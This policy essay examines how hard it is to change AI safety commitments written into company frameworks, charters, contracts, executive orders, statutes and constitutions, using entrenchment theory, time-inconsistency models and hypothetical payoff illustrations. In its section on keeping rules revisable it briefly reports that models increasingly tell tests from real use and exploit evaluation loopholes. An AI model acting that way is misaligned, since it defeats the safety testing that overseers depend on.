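# How Durable AI Governance Commitments Are in Constitutions, Statutes, Executive Policy and Company Frameworks

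## Where an AI commitment can be written, and what it takes to change it

Governments and AI companies have made many public promises about safety, including promises to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, and hold it back if the safeguards are not ready. Each is a commitment, meaning a statement by a government or company that it will or will not do a specified thing. Some of these commitments are written into law, but most are not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that companies still manage the risks of their most capable models largely voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn the practice into legal duties.

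How long a commitment lasts depends a good deal on where it is written. A company's board can replace a policy in an afternoon, while an amendment to the US Constitution needs ratification by 38 states. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than an ordinary decision of the body that made it. Entrenchment is a matter of degree, and Gilbert (2017), in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, finds it in city charters, articles of incorporation and the governing documents of homeowners' associations as well as in national constitutions.

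Formal entrenchment works through a written procedure, such as a supermajority vote or a referendum. Functional entrenchment comes from interests, institutions or costs that have developed around a rule, whatever the written procedure. The usual example is Social Security, the US public pension, which Levinson and Sachs (2015) discuss at length in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*. Congress could repeal it by the same steps as any other statute, but the programme created many beneficiaries who defend it, as Franklin Roosevelt intended. Levinson and Sachs also caution that a long-lasting rule is not entrenched if it survives because most people still want it, as laws against homicide have done without needing protection from voters.

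The revisable policy, at the other end of the scale, is a rule that its author can change alone. Examples include executive orders and the kind of document in which AI companies have made most of their safety promises.

### What the companies have promised

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. The first appeared in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

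Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. In the version of Anthropic's framework that METR surveyed, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky on the general form of such rules: "if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place."

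A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

Governments have also written triggers, usually using the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares two. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10^26. The two triggers are similar, but the US one was easier to undo because it was in an executive order, which a president can revoke alone, rather than in legislation.

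### The levels and their procedures

The steps below are for changing a rule in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Two of the disclosure duties come from newer instruments, California's 2025 law on frontier AI (SB 53) and the code of practice that companies can sign under the EU's AI Act.

| Where the rule stands | Who can change it | By what step | How fast | Who must hear of it | Who can enforce it meanwhile |
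|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company alone | Approval by executives or the board, as the company's own policy provides | Days | The public, within 30 days of a material change (large developers under SB 53); the EU's AI Office, within five business days (signatories of the EU code) | The company; California's attorney general where SB 53 applies |
| Company charter | Directors and shareholders | Board resolution, then a shareholder vote, by majority unless the charter sets a higher bar | Weeks to months | Shareholders, and the state office that files the amendment | Shareholders, through the courts |
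| Contract | The parties jointly | Agreed amendment, or termination on the contract's own terms | Days, if all agree | The other parties | The other parties, through the courts |
| Executive order | The sitting president | Signature on a new order | One day | The public, through the Federal Register | The president and the agencies; outsiders rarely |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress by statute | Published proposal, public comment, final rule with reasons | Months to years | The public, before the change | The agency and the courts |
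| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Majorities in both chambers and a signature, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Usually months to years | The public, through the bill and the votes on it | Agencies, prosecutors and courts |
| US Constitution | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both chambers, then three-quarters of the states | Usually years | The public, in every state | The courts |

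Treaties differ from these levels because a state shares control of the text with other states. Amending some treaties, such as the United Nations Charter, takes a supermajority of members. A government that wants to escape a treaty will often find it easier to withdraw than to amend it, after giving whatever notice the treaty requires.

### One promise at every level

One example is the promise "no release of a model above threshold X without safeguard Y", where X is the weapons threshold just described and Y is a set of measures that prevent users from getting such help and thieves from stealing the model. Suppose whoever made the promise wants to drop it.

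A company can change a commitment in its own safety framework without outside permission. METR collected several companies' procedures for making such changes, and none of the clauses it quotes gives an outsider a veto. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors. OpenAI routes changes through an internal Safety Advisory Group. At Microsoft, the chief responsible AI officer reviews them. Magic, a small coding company, requires board approval with input from external advisers.

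A company can also weaken a commitment without deleting it, by raising the threshold that triggers it, requiring less in response, or changing "will" to "may". Magic states in its policy that it may raise its threshold as evidence comes in. Some companies have deleted commitments outright. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic accurately calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a voluntary framework and has continued to revise it, with version 3.4 taking effect on July 8, 2026.

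SB 53 obliges a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a release above X without Y could break the law for as long as the sentence stands. But the company may still rewrite the sentence, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute's wording apparently allows a company to amend its framework, release the model the next day and give its reasons three weeks later.

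Moving the promise into the company's charter, the founding document it files with a state, gives shareholders a say in changing it. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, an amendment ordinarily requires a resolution from the directors and approval from the holders of a majority of the voting shares, though the founders can write a higher threshold into the charter. The shareholder vote adds little protection if the people who want to drop the promise also control most of the votes.

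To change a commitment in a contract, a company needs the consent of the other party, perhaps a large customer or a government, which has its own interests. Without that consent, the company has to wait for the contract to lapse, use a termination clause or pay for the breach. But a contract protects the commitment only while the other party cares about it. If both sides want out, they can sign an amendment, and the public may never learn of it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study covering the period to June 2026, lists five developers that have agreed with the US government to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. This is a smaller commitment than promising to withhold a model.

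A president who put the promise in an executive order would first need an existing statute that gave the government power over private releases, since an order mainly directs federal agencies. The next president could cancel the order with a signature. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its 10^26 threshold, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The EU's 10^25 threshold is still law and could not have been removed in a day. One pair of cases proves little, though, and the two jurisdictions differ in much besides procedure.

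If an agency had already turned the order into a regulation, the new president could not have undone it with a signature alone. The agency would have to publish a proposal to repeal the rule, take comments, answer the serious ones and give reasons that could survive a lawsuit. Congress can repeal a recent rule faster through a joint resolution, which senators cannot filibuster, if the president signs it. The agency can also leave the rule in place and stop enforcing it, which is quicker and draws less attention.

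To drop the promise from a federal statute, its opponents need the support of the House, the Senate and the president, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to close debate. Congress cannot add legal barriers beyond these. Levinson and Sachs explain that US law has long barred a legislature from passing an unrepealable statute or requiring a supermajority for repeal, because one majority may not bind the next. A coalition that fears losing power must therefore rely on functional protection. In their climate policy example, backers might create tradeable emissions permits so that the holders have a stake in the scheme, or give broad powers to a sympathetic agency. A testing industry that earns its revenue from Y might protect the AI promise in a similar way, as might developers that have already paid for Y and do not want their rivals to skip it.

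A state legislature can repeal a state statute, and Congress can also preempt it, meaning that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and White House recommendations of March 2026 that asked Congress to preempt them.

In a constitution, the promise would need different wording, because the US Constitution mostly restrains governments, not private companies. It might read "Congress shall prohibit the release of...". Removing it would take two-thirds of the House and Senate and then three-quarters of the states. State constitutions are usually easier to amend, though not always easy. Gilbert cites Idaho, which requires two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of the voters, and Delaware, where two successive legislatures must approve by supermajority. Albert (2017), in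 *Constitutional Handcuffs*, places such rules on a scale from provisional entrenchment to permanent entrenchment, under which no procedure can remove a provision.

A government facing such a difficult amendment process would probably argue in court about what counts as a "release", or whether some cheaper measure satisfies Y, rather than attempt an amendment. Gilbert observes that judges have more freedom to reinterpret a deeply entrenched text, since hardly anyone can overrule them by changing it.

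The documents that AI companies call constitutions have none of these constitutional protections. In this usage, a constitution is a plain-text statement of values and principles that a developer uses in training a model. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the usage as a loose borrowing from political theory. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) also distinguishes the training document, which shapes how one model tends to behave, from an entrenched legal constitution, whose higher rules are harder to amend than the rules beneath them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which specifies how its models should behave, are policies that the companies can revise, as they can a safety framework.

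### Difficulty, visibility and compliance

The procedures in the table mostly concern how hard a rule is to change. Two other properties matter as much to anyone relying on a promise, and a rule can be hard to change without having either.

Commitments also differ in whether outsiders can see when they change. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of company frameworks, counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the company must disclose, or the consequence of a result. A silent revision is a material change that the company's own account of the revision does not identify. The EU code calls for a changelog that describes how and why a framework has changed, and SB 53 calls for a justification, but Zhu points out that neither requires the company to list every commitment it has altered. A commitment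 can be easy to change and still be changed visibly. Anthropic remains free to alter its policy, but it has published a marked-up comparison for every revision from version 2.2 onward, so readers can see each altered word. A private contract may be hard for either party to escape but hidden from everyone else.

The other property is compliance while the rule stands. James Madison worried that constitutional limits would prove to be "parchment barriers", and Gilbert, whose subject is amendment, assumes that officials obey. That assumption would be unsafe to make about AI companies. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. If a company releases a model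 above X without Y and leaves its framework unchanged, it has broken its commitment without revising it, so comparing versions of the framework would not reveal the breach.

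## Reasons to make a commitment hard to change, and reasons not to

A company that can drop a promise whenever it likes is free to correct its mistakes, but others have less reason to rely on its promises. Economists explained why in the 1970s, mostly in work on inflation. Lawyers and political theorists had been arguing for much longer about whether lawmakers should bind their successors.

### Promises that their authors will want to break

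Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that always makes the best decision available at the time can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the background paper for their 2004 Nobel Prize presents it as the article's key insight.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but if houses do go up, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let them flood. People know this, so they build, and army engineers then put up the levees. Announcing that there will be no levees does not help, because everyone can see that the government will build them once the houses exist. The government needs a law against building on the plain. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once somebody has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every manufacturer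 copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would put less effort into inventing.

A two-period model shows where the loss comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ be the public's decisions in each period, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and S a measure of social welfare that depends on all four. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond to policy, and x₁ depends partly on the policy that people expect later. Changing π₂ therefore affects welfare in two ways:

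- With early decisions held fixed: ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂)
- Through early decisions: (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The best plan sets the sum of the two lines to zero. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as settled, so it sets only the top line to zero. The two policies are the same only if expectations about π₂ do not affect early decisions, or if those decisions do not affect welfare.

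Kydland and Prescott applied this to inflation. In their model, a government can push unemployment below its natural rate only by producing more inflation than people expect, and it is tempted to do so in every period. People learn to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment. The two economists stressed that this can happen without anyone being foolish or malicious.

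A pause commitment has a similar structure. While the danger is distant, a developer gains from promising to pause, because legislators may hold off regulating it and cautious researchers may be more willing to work for it. By the time a model crosses the threshold for pausing, the developer has already had most of those benefits, and pausing would mean giving up revenue from a release. Anyone who foresees this will trust the promise less from the start.

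Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure, and institutions that make the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. However, their argument for choosing among rules assumed that economists understood the economy well enough to predict how each rule would perform, and they did not think anyone yet did.

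### Binding oneself and binding others

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster examined the psychology of how individuals bind themselves, using the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster defined self-binding as making a decision now that sets up some cause in the outside world, in order to make a particular later decision more likely. A private resolution to be strong does not qualify. By that standard, a policy that a company can rewrite alone is only a weak restraint, except to the extent that rewriting it would drive away staff or customers or damage the company's reputation.

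Ulysses expects his judgment to fail, but the government in Kydland and Prescott's model gets a poor result even though it judges correctly at every moment. Either could happen at an AI company. Executives close to a launch may persuade themselves that a worrying test result means nothing, or they may judge correctly that keeping an old promise is no longer in the company's interest.

Elster later doubted that the Ulysses story fits constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that the people who write them are often trying to bind others, such as political opponents or later generations who never agreed to be bound. He also noted that an individual can ask someone else to enforce a commitment, while a society has little outside itself that could do so. International institutions are a partial exception. An AI law that a coalition rushes through before an election it expects to lose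 would fit Elster's later account much better than his earlier one.

Restraint can nevertheless benefit the party it binds. A king who can repudiate his debts will struggle to borrow, because lenders know that he can. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, whose winners wanted secure property and an end to confiscation by the Crown. It argues, using evidence from capital markets, that the institutions they set up allowed the government to make a credible commitment to respect property rights, meaning a promise that others had good reason to believe. The evidence cannot cleanly isolate the effect of the institutions, because England is a single case and much else changed there after 1688.

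A rule that the sovereign can readily revise has different economic effects from the same rule when the sovereign cannot, according to a passage reproduced by the educational site PolicyEd. The same is plausibly true of AI regulation. A developer that must spend heavily to protect its model weights will want assurance that its rivals will still face the same requirement next year. If it expects the government to abandon the rule, it may do better to delay the spending.

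### Whether a legislature may bind its successors

Under the traditional rule in English and American law, a legislature may not bind its successors. William Blackstone reasoned in the eighteenth century that an earlier Parliament cannot be superior to a later one, because every Parliament has equal and absolute authority. The US Supreme Court applied the principle in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), holding that the Ohio legislature could move a county seat even though an earlier statute had "permanently established" it in the town of Canfield.

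Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that courts and scholars should discard the rule. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A simple majority could get round this by first repealing the two-thirds requirement, so the requirement must also apply to its own repeal. They see no logical obstacle to such a law and find several uses for it. Lenders might charge a government less interest if cancelling the debt took a supermajority. Members of Congress who agree that some military bases should close, but who each expect to fight for the base in their own district, might all prefer to commit themselves beforehand.

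They argue that Blackstone's appeal to equality does not settle whether a legislature may bind its successors, because a rule that let every legislature do so would also treat them all equally. They add that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which make a statute expire on a set date, even though these clauses also restrict a later legislature by requiring it to act to keep the statute in force. They also question the history. The statutes that united England with Scotland and later Ireland contained terms meant to bind future Parliaments, and some of those terms held for a long time before nineteenth-century Parliaments disregarded them.

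In Posner and Vermeule's most effective example, a legislature cannot protect its bicycle ban from repeal, so it tears up the park's smooth concrete paths and lays gravel. A later majority can allow bicycles again but must pay for the repaving. Protecting the ban from repeal and laying gravel both frustrate that majority by making its preferred policy expensive, and Posner and Vermeule ask why the law should forbid the first and permit the second.

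Posner and Vermeule hold that a later statute violating the two-thirds requirement would be illegal, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce the requirement against it. Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, argues that this omission leaves their case incoherent. He also warns that entrenchment could burden later generations unfairly and let special interests abuse a temporary advantage, and he wants future legislatures to have ways of adjusting the law. His point about courts matters in practice because, if no court will disregard the later statute, the protection depends on the self-restraint of the majority that wants to repeal the law.

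Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, also defended the traditional rule. In their example, as Levinson and Sachs report it, a narrow majority bans capital punishment, knows that angry voters will remove it from office, and protects the ban from its successors. Roberts and Chemerinsky fear that a majority with extreme views could do far more damage if its laws outlasted it. They also argue that later legislatures will have better information. That objection seems especially strong for AI, because a legislature might be setting rules for models that nobody has built yet.

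Congress already gives some statutes an expiry date because it wants more flexibility than usual in those areas, and Posner and Vermeule would let it choose more stability in others. This leaves open whether AI needs more flexibility or more stability.

A later majority might also evade an entrenched rule without repealing it. It might keep the bicycle ban but define a bicycle as a vehicle made before 1900, or tell the park police to concentrate on litter instead of enforcing the ban. Posner and Vermeule regard this as an ordinary problem of interpretation, which courts face with every kind of law. They are probably right, but a rule can still lose its effect when its wording is entrenched.

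### Protection without a special procedure

The gravel path is a case of functional entrenchment, and Levinson and Sachs argue that such cases are the norm in politics. One method is to strengthen a rule's supporters or weaken its opponents. From the late 1930s, unions tried to weaken conservative Democrats' control of the American South by registering black and poor white voters and paying poll taxes for those who could not afford them. Southern legislatures passed laws to weaken the unions, including a 1943 Texas act that banned them from making political contributions. Entrenchment can also be a side effect, as when airline deregulation left the industry less united and so less able to press for a return to the old cartel.

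Another method is to change who takes part in the political community. In Levinson and Sachs's climate example, the coalition might drive polluting industries offshore, where they would have less influence over domestic politics. Politicians can also move a decision to a court, an agency or an international body that they expect to be more sympathetic than the next legislature.

Sunk costs and habit sometimes protect a commitment. Levinson and Sachs draw on the political scientist Paul Pierson, who found that institutions become hard to replace when they were expensive to set up and people have organised their affairs around them. A shared format for AI safety tests, whether good or bad, could last for that reason once companies have built the software and auditors have learned to read the results.

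Contracts fall between the formal and functional kinds of entrenchment. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court repeated the principle that one legislature may not bind another, but held that the government had broken its contracts with a group of financial institutions. Levinson and Sachs read the decision to mean that the government owes only money for such a breach. If so, a later Congress can still change the policy if the government pays for the breach.

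The written procedure for changing a rule is therefore a poor guide to how long the rule will last. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, went further, saying that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient for functional entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs also show that entrenchment is hard to define, because a rule may be hard to change compared with an ordinary majority vote or compared with how hard it was to make. The US Constitution is clearly entrenched by the first measure but may not be by the second, because adopting it was also very difficult.

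Barber (2016), in *Why entrench?*, defines entrenchment by procedure. An institution normally makes all its law in the same way, with the same quorum and number of votes on each proposal. Barber says entrenchment requires a special and more difficult process. Perry (2015) describes *Entrenching and Undercutting* as an account of the kinds of entrenchment, the reasons for it, and how the kinds and reasons match up.

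Matching the protection to the problem matters for AI promises because the available protections address different problems. A waiting period helps against haste. A supermajority requirement may stop a small faction from taking over a decision, but it does little against haste if everyone is in the same hurry. Neither removes the temptation Kydland and Prescott described, which is to break a promise once it becomes burdensome to keep. Countering that temptation requires someone to make the consequences of breaking the promise worse than the burden of keeping it.

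### Illustration 1: two developers and a promise to pause

Developers A and B are each about to finish a model above a danger threshold. Each would like both to pause until safeguards are ready, but neither wants to pause alone and lose customers. The payoffs below are hypothetical, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
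| **A continues** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Each firm does better by copying the other. If B pauses, A gets 8 by pausing and 6 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 0 by pausing. The same holds for B, so the firms could settle on either both pausing or both continuing.

Now A publishes an unconditional promise to pause. B has reason to doubt it, because A would gain 4 by breaking it if B continued. Even if A secretly planned to continue, it would want B to believe the promise, since A would get 6 if B paused and only 4 if B did not. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of what A will do. If q is the probability that A pauses, B's expected payoff is 8q from pausing and 6q + 4(1 − q) from continuing, so B will pause only if q is above two-thirds.

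Suppose A signs a contract that imposes a penalty of 5 if it continues. Its payoffs for continuing fall to 1 if B pauses and −1 if B does not, while its payoffs for pausing are still 8 and 0. A is now better off pausing whatever B does. B can work this out, so B pauses as well and both firms get 8. A never incurs the penalty, and B does not need to sign anything.

With a penalty of 2, A would still prefer to continue if B continued, but A would need to be only one-third sure that B will pause, instead of two-thirds. To make A pause in every case, the expected penalty has to exceed 4. If the penalty for a breach is 5 but outsiders would detect a breach only 60% of the time, the expected penalty is 3. If A could cancel the obligation by rewriting its own policy, losing only 1 in reputation, the real penalty is 1, regardless of the figure in the policy.

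The result also depends on both firms preferring a joint pause to a solo lead. If the payoff for continuing while the other firm pauses rises from 6 to 9, B will continue even if it is certain that A will pause. Binding A alone would then leave A with 0 and B with 9, so both firms need a penalty in this version. This is the kind of collective action problem that Anthropic has cited to explain its own policy.

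A developer can protect itself with a competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. A commitment with this clause is easier to believe because it does not require the developer to pause alone. But the clause also lets both firms continue, each citing the other as justification.

### Illustration 2: a threshold that may be wrong

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes how insulating law from change lets people predict it and rely on it but also frustrates democratic majorities. When the commitment is a capability threshold, a majority that wants to change it might be right that the threshold is in the wrong place.

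Suppose a threshold blocks the release of certain models, and w is the probability that those models are harmless. If the rule is locked and wrong, the delay to useful products causes a loss of 20. If the author is free to drop the rule, the author corrects that mistake without loss, but when the rule is right, there is a 30% chance that the author gives in to commercial or political pressure and drops it anyway, causing a loss of 50. These numbers are also hypothetical.

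If w is the chance that the threshold is wrong, locking the rule has an expected loss of 20w, and leaving it free to change has an expected loss of 0.3 × 50 × (1 − w), or 15(1 − w). When w is 20%, the expected loss is 4 if the rule is locked and 12 if it is not. When w is 60%, the losses are 12 and 6. The two are equal when w is about 43%.

Much of the disagreement over entrenching AI rules is probably about the inputs to a calculation like this. Someone who puts the harm at 500 would lock the rule unless the chance of error were above 88%, while someone who thinks companies rarely give in to pressure would leave it unlocked even at a much lower chance of error. The calculation also makes locking look better than it is, because it ignores the possibility that a threshold turns out to be too lax and the lock stops the rule's author from tightening it.

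The case for locking a threshold can also weaken over time. Suppose the threshold is right today but has a 20% chance of going out of date each year. The chance that it is wrong is then 20% after one year, 36% after two and 49% after three. On the original numbers, locking is still the better choice after two years but the worse one after three.

### The case for keeping AI rules revisable

There are good reasons to think w is high for AI. Thresholds depend on tests, and Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguished a test from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. A company could follow its framework exactly and still release a model above the threshold. In a foreword to the same report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls global frameworks for managing these risks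 "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

AI also changes faster than most legislatures act. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Kydland and Prescott proposed a two-year delay before new fiscal rules take effect. If an AI rule had the same delay and progress continued at that rate, agents could complete tasks at least nine times as long when the rule took effect as when Congress passed it.

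A rule can also become obsolete because what it measures no longer tracks the risk. The American and European triggers described earlier are based on the computation used in training. But Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A model could become much more capable this way without getting closer to a limit on training computation. If a constitution contained that limit, regulators might spend years defending a number that no longer separated dangerous models from harmless ones.

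Bengio and colleagues describe the policymaker's position as an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Rules that are easy to revise let a government act on weak evidence and correct itself later, but they also let it abandon a rule that was working. Weak evidence makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the government is correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure.

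### Entrenching the procedure and leaving the content open

One reply is to protect the procedure for changing a rule while leaving its technical content open to revision. A statute could require every large developer to maintain a threshold for help with biological weapons, publish any proposed change with reasons, obtain an outside review, and wait six months before relying on the new text. The developer could still replace a bad test or a misplaced number, but it could not rush a change through the week before a launch.

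The legal objections to entrenchment are weaker against such rules. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a legal blog post, considers rules that Congress might adopt to obstruct a bill to move the national capital, such as limits on when members may introduce it and a hearing requirement. According to the post, some opponents of entrenchment would object to some of these rules, but none would object to all of them. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments*, also rejects a single answer for all rules and asks, for each type of constitutional norm, whether there are good reasons to constrain the legislature.

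Ghoroghi proposes something similar for AI agents that manage buildings. Designers would decide how hard each level of rules should be to amend, so that people could easily revise the rules that need revising without making the others easier to change. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that it works for agents in buildings, let alone for the companies that develop AI models.

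The second illustration gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Suppose the threshold can change only after six months' public notice. If the threshold is wrong, waiting costs 5 instead of 20. If it is right, the publicity and delay cut the chance that the author gives in from 30% to 10%, for an expected cost of 5. The expected cost is therefore 5 whatever the value of w. Requiring notice has a lower expected cost than locking the threshold if w is above 25%, and a lower expected cost than complete freedom to change it if w is below 67%.

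Nearly everything here depends on the fall from 30% to 10%. If nobody uses the six months to object, sue, resign or legislate, the author gives in as often as before, and the delay only makes mistakes slower to correct. Outsiders also have no time to object beforehand if a developer may act on the new text before giving its reasons, as SB 53 apparently allows.

Any scheme that makes commitments slow to change has to allow for emergencies. Kydland and Prescott exempted emergencies from their slow procedure, and an AI developer might need to strengthen a safeguard overnight. Letting companies tighten rules immediately but making them wait to loosen them would deal with that case, although a change that raises one threshold and lowers another is not clearly a tightening or a loosening. A wider exception would be easier to abuse, because it would work as a competitor clause if a rival's release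 counted as an emergency.

A protected procedure also cannot guarantee a good result. A company could give notice, obtain its review, wait the full six months and then raise the threshold to a level that no model will ever reach. To prevent that, some of the rule's substance would have to be hard to change too, perhaps a general duty not to release a model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons, while the tests and numbers could still be revised. Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular test satisfied the duty, and a company that wanted to escape the rule would focus on influencing that decision.

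## How long constitutions, statutes and executive orders last

The two illustrations above used invented probabilities. Nobody has measured the real ones, because company safety frameworks and the main laws on frontier AI are still too new. But researchers have measured how long many older rules lasted, and their results give some idea of how much a rule's durability depends on the written procedure for changing it.

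### Hazard rates

Many of these studies use survival analysis, a method medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given period if it has lasted until then. Suppose governments adopt 100 rules and repeal 10 in the first year and 9 in the second. The hazard rate is 10% in both years, because only 90 rules were left at the start of the second. If it stayed at 10%, about half the rules would be gone after six and a half years, and about 35 would remain after ten.

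A researcher can then estimate how much a war, an election or a feature of the rule raises or lowers the hazard. The method also uses rules still in force when the data end. If a government adopted such a rule four years earlier, the rule counts as having lasted at least four years.

Estimates of how long a constitution, statute or executive order lasts depend on what the researcher counts as its end. A country can replace its constitution, amend it or ignore it, and a study of replacement provides little information about the other two.

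### The lifespan of constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, collected data on the dates and contents of national constitutions and analysed their replacement as an epidemiologist would analyse deaths. They developed this work into a book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), which covers constitutions since 1789. Only half of them last more than nineteen years, the term after which Thomas Jefferson had proposed that constitutions should expire. If the risk of replacement were constant, it would be about 3.6% a year.

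The figure depends heavily on the sample. Albert told Leviton, in *Made to Be Broken*, that it includes constitutions that lasted a year or even a month, and that the average in democracies is 43 years. Established democracies have fewer of the coups and civil wars that end constitutions, so the 43-year average does not mean that democracies write better constitutions.

In their 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues treated ambitious executives as a principal threat to constitutions and found that wars and other crises destabilised constitutions. They concluded in the book that good design can lower the risk substantially. One feature they favoured was flexibility, meaning that a constitution is reasonably easy to amend. If a country cannot adjust its constitution, people who want a change have more reason to replace it entirely. A very demanding amendment procedure may therefore protect a clause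 for decades and then contribute to the loss of the whole constitution.

This evidence is observational, since countries choose their own constitutions. A country whose parties compromise easily might write a flexible constitution and also keep it for a long time, without the flexibility making it last. In *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) noted that the 2009 model covered design and current conditions but that little was known about slower influences, so they added geography, diversity and historical legacies.

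### Whether the amendment procedure predicts amendment

Lawyers often call the US Constitution the hardest in the world to amend. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found the evidence for this claim weaker than its popularity suggests. They argued that countries differ in their amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable, regardless of the proposal. Politicians in one country might consider amendment routine, while those in another country with the same two-thirds vote requirement consider it almost always wrong.

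Ginsburg and Melton had no survey of such attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution. In their analysis, this rate predicted constitutional change better than the choice of amendment rule did.

Measuring a country's amendment culture by the amendment rate under its previous constitution has an obvious weakness. Countries often keep the same amendment procedure when they replace a constitution, so a low rate under the old text may reflect a difficult procedure rather than a reluctant culture. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that the first constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, which gives the country the lowest possible score for amendment culture. But amending the Articles required the agreement of every state legislature. Several proposals failed because one or two states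 refused, which is poor evidence of a national distaste for amendment.

Tarabar and Young (2021) avoided this difficulty by using Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which are scores for national values that do not depend on a country's constitutional history. They found that individualistic and long-term-oriented societies amend their constitutions more often, and societies that dislike uncertainty amend them less often. Those scores describe general attitudes to life, so they are only a rough stand-in for attitudes to a constitution. Together, the two studies make it likely that culture matters, but neither establishes that the amendment procedure does not. A government that copied another country's amendment rule to protect an AI commitment could not count on the same rate of amendment.

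### Rights that governments observe

A constitutional clause can last for a century without anyone obeying it. Chilton and Versteeg have studied this problem by comparing the rights in countries' constitutions with how well governments respected them. *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights* describes their database, for which Versteeg read every national constitution in force in 1946, and every later amendment or replacement, and coded them for more than a hundred features.

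In *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, Chilton and Versteeg report no link between constitutional protection and better outcomes for free speech, freedom of movement, the prohibition of torture, or the rights to education and healthcare. They did find better outcomes where constitutions protected freedom of religion and the rights to unionise and form political parties.

Their explanation is that these last rights belong in practice to organisations. A union or a church has members, money and a continuing reason to resist when the government breaks the rule, while a person facing torture usually has none of these. This resembles the functional entrenchment described earlier, except that here the organised group gets the government to obey a text instead of preventing its repeal.

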